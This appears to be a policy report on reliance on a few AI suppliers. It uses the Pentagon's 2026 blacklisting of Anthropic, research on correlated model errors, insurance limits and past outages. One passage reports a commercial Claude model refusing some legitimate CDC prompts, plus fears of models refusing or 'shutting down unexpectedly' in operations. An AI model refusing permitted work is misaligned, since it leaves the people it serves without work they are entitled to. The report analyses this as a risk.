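The military's more established uses of AI resemble those of an airline or a freight company. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the military already relies on AI for logistics and predictive maintenance, and increasingly uses it for planning and operations. Predictive maintenance software estimates when a part is likely to fail so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. If the software disappeared for a month, they could go back to replacing parts on a fixed schedule, but they would throw away some good parts and miss some bad ones, and fewer aircraft would be ready to fly.

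Intelligence analysis and targeting leave less time to adjust. The software company Palantir supplies the military with the Maven Smart System, a platform for both. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Capital Brief, Maven included Claude and drew on a vast amount of classified data in the Iran campaign to provide targets in real time and rank them by priority. Analysts can study images and intercepted messages without a language model, but more slowly. A commander who had planned a campaign around Maven's pace would probably notice the loss of the model within hours.

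In 2026 Steve Feinberg, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, made Maven a "program of record", meaning an established programme with its own funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that he did this so that Maven could eventually be integrated across the military's command and control systems.

In office work, by contrast, few staff would miss GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform where they use chatbots, for a day. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that subordinates must run every product through AI before bringing it in. But another could not build agents on the platform or connect it to an inbox, and said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems.

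In his strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth told the department to adopt AI quickly. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepted the clause could not forbid any use that the law allowed.

Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret facility clearance and won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, later told reporters it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model".

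### How the dispute unfolded

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

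Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic deciding how the military could use Claude. Officials said a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic's limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

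On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow "all lawful uses". If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

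The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and similar users six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during that period. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

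The war in Iran was under way within days of the order. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, relayed a CBS News report that the military used Claude in operations there after Trump's announcement. The phase-out period allowed this use, although the headline suggests a breach of the ban. Amodei also wanted the service to continue and said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat.

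Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two procurement laws. One of them defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and officials had earlier interpreted it as aimed at foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Such a designation shuts a company out of contracts, so it is legally different from naming AI as critical infrastructure. The next morning, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

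### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the procurement law. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

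On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

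The California record casts doubt on one version of that fear. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The model does not change on its own, and updating it requires training a new one, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before use.

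Even if no one interferes with a model, it can also fail its user by refusing a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also argued in court that Anthropic could build its own moral judgments into a future model without telling the Pentagon. Testing before deployment should catch many such refusals, but probably not all.

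The Pentagon had copies of the model that would apparently have kept running without the supplier, unlike a bank that calls a remote model. Its greater risk was falling behind as newer models came out. Michael raised this worry in September when he asked what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model "hadn't kept up with the frontier".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, so the appeals ruling stood.

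### What it took to replace Claude

At the outset, people close to the work expected removing Claude to be hard. One defence official said that disentangling it would be a "huge pain in the ass", according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Palantir used Claude for its most sensitive military work, and Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters reporting repeated in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A prompt written for one model often works less well on another, so engineers have to rewrite and retest it. Estimates of the time needed ranged from 12 to 18 months, according to the news aggregator Circlo, a weak source but the only one with a forecast from the time.

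On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told leaders that they could seek exemptions from the six-month ramp-down of Anthropic use in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). It is not clear whether any unit received one.

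Davies's second memo, dated 2 April, extended the deadline by about a month, to 29 September. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's first memo implied 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found the two memos almost identical, except that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin had suspended the designation a week before the second memo, which may explain both changes better than technical difficulty does.

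Some of the delay was bureaucratic. The Air Force did not issue its own one-page order until 21 May, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report every use of Anthropic products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. Claude could also be hard to find, because software companies build on one another's products and a contractor may not know that an application it bought calls Claude.

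Replacement suppliers were available from the start. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". Maven's switch therefore probably took less than five months, during a war. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

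It is less certain how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. Both men had strong reasons to make these claims, since Michael had written the memo against Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven. According to Circlo's summary from March, defence IT staff and contractors preferred Claude to Grok. Rival models also improved over those months, so even if the switch was smooth in summer, it might not have been in March.

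There seems to be no public total for the cost of the switch. It probably includes engineers' time, security testing, amended contracts and lost productivity, and contractors paid for at least part of it. Trade associations told the California court that their members had seen "workflows thrown into disarray" and had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, but a supplier's lost revenue is a poor measure of the cost of replacing it.

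### Did dependence protect Anthropic?

The agencies that depended least on Claude dropped it fastest. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, and the Treasury had removed the models within about a week. The Pentagon called Anthropic a threat to national security, but gave itself six months to remove the models and a procedure for exemptions. Officials probably wouldn't have left a supposed saboteur's model inside a targeting system for that long unless they thought that removing it sooner would do more harm.

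That time protected the military's use of Claude but did little for the company. While soldiers kept using the model, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with doubts about the relationship, and contractors began looking for ways to drop it. The fifth step of the argument, that saving the service means saving the company, did not hold here, because Trump and Hegseth could order the company to keep supplying the military while they looked for a replacement.

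Better evidence that a valuable system wins favour came in April, when Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a new model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, for cyber defence. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and according to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model. The government wanted a capability it could not easily get elsewhere, even from a company it had just called a danger. But Lin's injunction had already lifted the ban, so agencies did not have to make an exception for Anthropic. The administration was still divided in September, when a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

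Claude may have been indispensable to Maven in the first week of March, but it was not indispensable over seven months, because several other companies had comparable models and wanted the contract. Hegseth made this point to Anthropic at the February meeting when he mentioned the department's "many other vendors". The dispute is good evidence that a government will punish a supplier it can replace within months. The outcome is also consistent with dependence giving a supplier no protection at all, but it doesn't establish that, because it is much weaker evidence of how a government would treat a supplier that would take five years to replace.

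Palantir may be a more instructive case than Anthropic. In the same spring that the Pentagon set out to remove Claude, it gave Palantir's Maven a permanent place in its budget and command systems. Soldiers use Maven every day without needing to know which model it runs on, so Palantir could change the model without changing their screens or procedures. Replacing Maven itself would mean retraining those soldiers and rebuilding its links to classified data. If dependence protects a military AI supplier, it will more likely be the one whose product people have learned to use.

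### Did dependence lead the government to seek control?

Hegseth's two threats had the same aim, which was to get Claude without the two limits. Lin treated them as contradictory, because a company that the government would compel to supply it under the Defense Production Act must be essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling the same company a danger to it. That is a persuasive reason to doubt that officials sincerely feared sabotage. But the two ideas are compatible for a customer who depends on a product, because the more the military needs Claude, the more it matters that someone else sets the limits on its use.

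Other facts count against this explanation. In his January memo, Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" from every AI supplier, including those the Pentagon hardly used, so the demand did not come from dependence on Claude. The government never carried out its threat to compel supply. It bought from Anthropic's competitors instead, and Michael described having several models as the "number one idea". After accepting the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI hastily added surveillance guardrails of the kind Anthropic had wanted, according to Scientific American. Officials would have had reason to fight OpenAI too if their whole purpose had been to control the terms.

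Lin's finding suggests a simpler motive, that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them in public. The appeals court rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, so the courts disagree about why the government acted. One case is not enough to separate the effect of dependence from the effects of personal hostility and the war. Anthropic was also solvent throughout, so the episode doesn't show whether the government would rescue a military supplier that ran out of money.

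In this dispute, the supplier said that its own system was not safe enough for certain uses, and the customer that relied on it wanted the restrictions removed. The dispute therefore does not test whether officials would switch off a dangerous model. The government put pressure on the company that set the safety limit, and did so as a buyer rather than as a reluctant regulator. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument, in its request for rehearing, that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. This is the losing side's argument, but other AI suppliers negotiating with the Pentagon will have noticed what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

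## How does reliance on a few AI suppliers create a single point of failure?

The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because other companies sold comparable models, but there were few of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 80 percent of the market for foundation models, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60 percent of the cloud computing behind AI agents. With so few suppliers, many unrelated customers depend on the same model or cloud service, which becomes a single point of failure for all of them.

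### Why supply concentrates

Training a model costs a developer the same however many customers it has. Suppose training costs $1 billion, and one developer answers 100 billion requests before its model is out of date while a rival answers 5 billion. The first developer needs one cent per request to recover the cost, and the rival needs 20 cents. The rival has to charge more, lose money or train a cheaper and probably weaker model, and it faces the same problem with the next generation of models.

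Large suppliers can also run their models more cheaply. An idle chip costs nearly as much to own as a busy one, and a supplier with customers in many industries and time zones can keep its chips busy for more of the day.

Integration then discourages customers from switching suppliers. A hospital that stores its records with one cloud company can often start using a model from that company's catalogue without moving data or vetting a new vendor. If it switched later, its engineers would have to redo their prompts and tests, as the Pentagon's contractors did.

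*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes businesses that use routing software to choose a model for each request from hundreds offered by dozens of providers. This makes them less dependent on any one developer, but if every request passes through the same routing service, that service is a new single point of failure.

### How unrelated users come to share a component

Vendors can tell a customer which model they use, but shared suppliers further down the chain are harder to discover. Suppose a bank's main tool uses one developer's model and its fallback uses a rival's. Both developers may rent computers in the same cloud region, a group of data centres in one area, so a fault there could stop both tools. If a chip maker failed, both tools would keep running at first, but the cloud companies that buy its chips would be unable to add capacity.

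Customers can also depend on the same software built on top of a model. Trout and colleagues cite a vulnerability that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have exposed sensitive customer data.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the failure of different models together, which can happen when their developers trained them on similar data. A second supplier protects a customer if the first breaks down, but it may not help if both models make the same mistake.

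Hacker and colleagues also criticise the EU's AI Act, which ties a model's "systemic risk" to its capabilities and presumes those capabilities from the amount of computing used to train it. Regulators who follow that definition may overlook a small model that much critical infrastructure relies on. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its two chapters on systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy, and it has no chapter on reliance on a few suppliers.

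### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each supplier's percentage market share and add the results. For three suppliers with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny suppliers scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index, here about 2.6. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

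The squared market shares in the HHI also help measure outage risk. Suppose each user relies on one supplier, and each supplier fails independently on a given day with probability p. The average share of users who lose service is p, however concentrated the market is, but in a more concentrated market the worst outages affect more users at once. The variance of the share losing service, which measures how far it swings around the average, is p(1 − p) × HHI ÷ 10,000. If p is 1 percent, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with ten equal suppliers, 6 with the 50-30-20 split and 10 with a monopoly.

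This relationship holds only if suppliers fail independently, which they do not if they share a lower layer. If the suppliers with 50 and 30 percent of the market rent from one cloud company and the third rents from another, the shares at the cloud layer are 80 and 20 percent, and the index is 6,800. An analyst who looked only at the models would report 3,800. The gap can be larger at the top of the supply chain. A market split equally among ten application vendors has an index of 1,000, even if all ten call the same model.

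Analysts could calculate the index separately for each layer if they had the data. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) includes an index of shared models, prompts and tools among its proposed indicators for projecting risk. Public figures allow only rough bounds. Three suppliers have 79 percent of UK financial firms' cloud and computing relationships, so the index for that layer is at least 2,080, its value if the three had equal shares.

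### Same average, worse days

Suppose a bank's fraud team, a hospital's triage desk, an ambulance dispatcher and a customs office each lose their AI system on 1 percent of days. If each has its own supplier and the suppliers fail independently, the probability that all four systems fail on the same day is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, which is about once in 270,000 years. If all four share one supplier, the probability is 1 percent, or three to four days a year.

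The expected number of failed services on any day is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, whether the four services share a supplier or use independent ones. Each service is down for three or four days a year either way, so no user can see the added danger of sharing in its own records, and no user gains anything by avoiding it. Sharing can even look more reliable from outside, because at least one of the four services is down on only 1 percent of days, compared with 3.9 percent when the suppliers are independent.

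The average is not a good enough guide, because four failures on one day often do more than four times the harm of one. Organisations help one another, so a hospital that loses its triage tool can send patients to the next, but not if both have lost it. If harm grew with the square of the number of failed services, average daily harm would be 0.041 with independent suppliers and 0.16 with a shared one, nearly four times as much.

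If a service adds a second supplier that also fails on 1 percent of days, and the two fail independently, both will be down on 0.01 percent of days. But if 10 percent of each supplier's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as a fault in a shared cloud region, that cause alone will stop both on 0.1 percent of days. Each supplier's other failures fall on 0.9 percent of days and coincide by chance on 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008 percent. Both suppliers are therefore down on about 0.11 percent of days, eleven times the figure for independent suppliers.

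| Share of failures with a common cause | Days when two suppliers are both down | Days when three suppliers are all down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

A second supplier is well worth having even if 10 percent of outages have a common cause, since it reduces total outages from three or four days a year to about one day every two and a half years. A third supplier adds almost nothing unless it avoids the common cause. A customer with two suppliers would do better to move one to a different cloud region than to sign another contract. The 10 percent figure is an assumption, and there seems to be no published estimate for AI suppliers.

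### Limited spare capacity

These calculations assume that the second supplier can take on the extra work. Suppose the largest supplier carries 60 units of load, and its rivals carry 40 but have enough computing capacity for 55 in total. If the largest supplier fails, the rivals can take on only 15 of its 60 units, or a quarter, and the other 45 go unserved.

A customer could test its fallback every month and never discover this problem, because nobody else is switching on test days. In a real failure, the 15 units might go to the customers that switched first or paid most, which may not include the ambulance dispatcher. Applications that automatically resend failed requests could also slow the rivals' service for their existing customers. The rivals could not fix the shortage that day, because it takes months or years to get new chips and build data centres.

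### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Different models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, covering 71 and 349 models. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent expected at random.

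Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only modestly. After allowing for other characteristics such as accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So a customer that picks the two most accurate models may get a pair with unusually similar weaknesses.

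Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A customer that used one as its main tool and the other as a fallback would have had little protection against errors and no obvious way to know it.

A badly worded question or a tempting wrong answer can mislead models, or people, that have nothing else in common, so it is useful to compare models' errors with people's as well as with random guessing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The gap is large, although the comparison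 is rough because the human range comes from earlier research.

Chen measured how often newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all fail at once. Among 67 models from 21 providers, all were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2 percent. A customer that could always pick the best model for each question would still have failed on those 17. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all would fail on only about 2 percent of questions.

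Data on pairs of suppliers can hide the risk that all of them fail together, even when the suppliers in every pair fail independently of each other. Suppose suppliers A and B each fail on half of all days, independently, and C fails on exactly those days when A and B are both working or both down. Any two of the three are then statistically independent. If all three were independent, they would all be down on one day in eight, but they are all down on one day in four.

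Chen's result rests on few events, and the 90 percent interval for the ratio of observed to predicted failures runs from 1.7 to 3.4. An error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong, and a few such errors among 17 questions would affect the result. The direction of the result still agrees with other research. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a model's maker and design as weak evidence that it will fail independently, and recommends that auditors compare how models behave.

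None of these studies measured outages. A second supplier probably protects better against outages than against shared errors, because two developers' models can make the same mistakes even when their data centres fail on different days. For a bank's fraud checks, shared errors may be the bigger worry, because a criminal who finds a trick that one model misses can try it at every bank.

### Monoculture without a breakdown

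Farmers who all plant the same crop variety can lose everything to one disease. Researchers use "monoculture" for the similar situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even if nothing breaks.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire in turn from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own human evaluators or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but the two firms together make worse hires than if both had kept their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second always gets the applicant the algorithm ranked second, whereas with separate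 rankings it can often still hire its own first choice, so the firms benefit from two independent opinions.

Kim and colleagues used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate 20 firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have been rejected by every firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20 percent. But some of those applicants were presumably poor matches for the job, and independent human evaluators might have rejected many of them too.

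Other theorists are less worried. Kim and colleagues cite work by Peng and Garg, who argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more employers to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total welfare a hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models.

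These limits apply to hiring, where a worse match for one firm may be a better one for another. They offer little reassurance about fraud detection, where an error shared by all banks has no such offsetting benefit. The part of the 2021 result about incentives carries over most easily. Each bank can be right to choose the most accurate model, and none has a reason to choose a slightly worse one for the sake of variety.

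### What happens as more AI agents share a model

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, apply the mathematics of bank lending to AI agents. A bank with 10,000 small loans can predict its losses fairly well if borrowers default for unrelated reasons, but not if they all default in the same recession. They treat a shared foundation model as a possible cause of similar simultaneous failures among AI agents.

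They write the harm from each agent as L = aJ + ξ. J is a shock that reaches every agent through the shared model, such as a bad update, and a is the agent's exposure to it. J is usually zero, but with probability p it takes the value M. ξ is harm from the agent's own mistakes, which they assume are independent of the shock and of other agents' mistakes. They then calculate the "expected shortfall", the average harm in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent.

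As the number of agents grows, their own mistakes average out to a predictable level, μ, but adding agents that run on the same model does not dilute the shared shock. If agents have an average exposure of 1, and p is no larger than the fraction q of outcomes that count as the worst, the expected shortfall per agent approaches Mp/q + μ. In one of their examples, M is 1, p is 3 percent, q is 5 percent and μ is 0.15. The shock then accounts for three-fifths of the worst outcomes, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with average harm of 0.18. Without the shock, the expected shortfall would fall to 0.15 in a large enough group.

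This result follows almost directly from the assumption that one shock reaches everyone. It is useful mainly for showing that a large number of users is not a safety margin. A regulator can't use it to estimate how likely the shock is. Nagaraj and Lee say that their numbers are illustrative and that the most important quantity is the hardest to estimate, since a group of agents may have experienced one such event or none.

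In one model, a compromise spreads from agent to agent, for example through shared passwords or tools. It dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, but can spread widely if the average is above one. At an average of 1.2, a large outbreak reaches 31 percent of agents, and at 1.6 it reaches 64 percent. Dividing the agents into groups that cannot reach each other limits the damage from a single starting point, but not from an attacker who can start in every group.

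Nagaraj and Lee mainly recommend limiting shared dependence on any one model before something goes wrong, because monitoring cannot undo an irreversible action such as a completed transfer. But their results show that agents on entirely different models can still create a shared risk if they copy one another more in a crisis, as traders sometimes do. These findings describe a possible future better than today's banks, very few of which let agents act with little human involvement.

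### Do live backups solve the problem?

A practical objection to the single-point-of-failure argument is that users prepare for a supplier to fail. Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep "hot backups" with other providers, which are live connections to a second model that can take over at once. On this view, if one developer's service failed, most applications would switch to a rival without their customers noticing. Trout and colleagues add that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, so a fault in one family may leave the others working.

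Hot backups are technically easy for many applications, and a developer who loses business in every outage has a good reason to set one up. But Trout and colleagues give no source for "most", and other evidence suggests that important users lack them. The Pentagon relied on one model in its most sensitive work until its dispute with Anthropic. Many UK financial firms know so little about the AI systems they buy that they probably could not confirm whether a vendor has a backup or where it runs.

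Even if most developers have backups, they would all need capacity at a second supplier on the same day. A backup also has to do the job acceptably, which is easier for a tool that summarises emails than for one that a hospital has tested for months on a particular model. Model families from the same provider may share its data centres, login system and staff, so switching between them protects better against a faulty model than against the loss of the company. Live backups therefore probably make short outages of a single model much less harmful than the four-service example suggests, but help less in a long outage at the largest supplier.

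### Why insurers worry about losses that arrive together

Insurers depend on their customers' failures being largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year because its AI system fails. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will have more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so a fund of $20 million is nearly always enough. If all 1,000 companies depend on one supplier that fails in one year out of 100, the expected payment is still $10 million a year, but all the claims come in the year the supplier fails. The insurer then owes $1 billion, and its $20 million fund would cover 2 percent of that.

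Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the chance that one failure causes losses for many policyholders at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with the public descriptions of 26 insurance products, extensions and exclusions. It found cover for many individual AI failures, such as false statements by a chatbot, but no public product that covers losses across many policyholders from the failure of one model provider. The paper quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a mistake by an AI provider.

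Insurers cover hurricanes, which also cause many losses at once. A hurricane hits one region, so insurers can spread the risk across others, and they can measure its strength. A faulty AI model, by contrast, can affect customers in every region on the same day, and insurers have no agreed scale for how bad the fault is. Leung and colleagues conclude that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

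For now, according to Trout and colleagues, insurers protect themselves by excluding large outages at AI providers and capping payments on each policy in the tens of millions of dollars. The report's lead author works for an AI insurer that would gain from a larger market, but the exclusions are a sign that insurers take shared failure seriously enough to turn business away. A company may therefore be insured against its AI tool's ordinary mistakes but not against an outage at the tool's supplier that also affects thousands of other customers.

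Leung and colleagues expect customers to spread their work across suppliers first. Groups of similar companies might then pool their risks, and a government guarantee would come last, if at all. They say that a supplier failure causing widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market would count against their view. It would suggest the problem is smaller than insurers fear.

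## What happened when shared suppliers failed or were attacked?

Shared suppliers have failed several times since 2024, leaving a record of who lost service, how they coped and whom governments helped. The best-documented cases involved Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims; CrowdStrike, which sells security software; and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing. None of these was a failure of AI, but all three are analogies for the failure of an AI supplier. AWS is the closest because many AI applications run in its data centres.

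### Change Healthcare, February 2024

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the US health company UnitedHealth, is a clearinghouse that passes claims from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to the insurers that pay them. FPM (2024), a journal for family doctors, cites a congressional report that Change Healthcare handled 15 billion medical claims a year. The US Justice Department sued in 2022 to stop UnitedHealth from buying Change Healthcare, but lost.

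On 21 February 2024 criminals locked Change's systems with ransomware. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that the attackers had got in nine days earlier through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to stop the attack from spreading, and paid a ransom of $22 million.

The shutdown delayed payments to providers and made it harder for patients to get care, according to the US physical therapists' association (APTA, 2024). In an American Hospital Association survey the following month, 94 percent of hospitals reported financial harm and 74 percent reported effects on patient care. Pharmacy claims were mostly moving again after about two weeks. Medical claims took about a month to start recovering, and Change Healthcare was still restoring some services long after that.

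Some providers switched to rival clearinghouses or sent paper claims, and the government told its own contractors to speed up the switch. But a new connection takes time to set up, and staff cannot process thousands of claims a day on paper. Many hospitals most needed cash to pay their staff while they waited.

On 9 March the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the federal health insurance programme for older people, offered providers advances on their future claims. It paid more than $2.55 billion to over 4,200 hospitals and similar providers, and about $717 million in 4,722 payments to doctors and other suppliers, according to Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *CMS Preparing to Close Program that Addressed Medicare Funding Issues* (2024). By mid-June CMS had recovered over 96 percent of the money by deducting it from later claims. It closed the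 scheme on 12 July (CMS, 2024).

The scheme paid out quickly but targeted the money poorly. CMS based each advance on 30 days of a provider's usual Medicare payments, so a hospital that had lost a week of claims could get as much as a similar one that had lost a month. University of Minnesota researchers found that CMS overpaid many hospitals while hundreds of others with significant losses received nothing, according to HealthLeaders' *CMS Overpaid Many Hospitals After Change Healthcare Cyberattack While Hundreds Missed Out*. CMS apparently did not know who depended on the supplier and how much, which a government needs to know if it wants to help users in an emergency.

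The US government lent money to the providers that used Change, but not to Change itself. UnitedHealth lent providers even more, over $6.5 billion by the time Witty testified in May. The attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion in 2024, but the company stayed profitable. The US health department opened an investigation into whether it had broken privacy rules.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

To watch computers for signs of intrusion, CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a new detection file to customers' Windows computers. According to the company's root-cause analysis, the file made Falcon check a 21st piece of data when the software had supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

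CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million machines had already crashed. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Many could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to restart them one at a time and delete the file by hand. About 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online ten days later.

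Hospitals postponed operations, and many family doctors in England lost access to patient records and went back to pen and paper. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Other large US airlines had the same faulty file but recovered sooner, so the damage depended heavily on how each customer had organised its work. Delta sued CrowdStrike, which blamed Delta's own systems.

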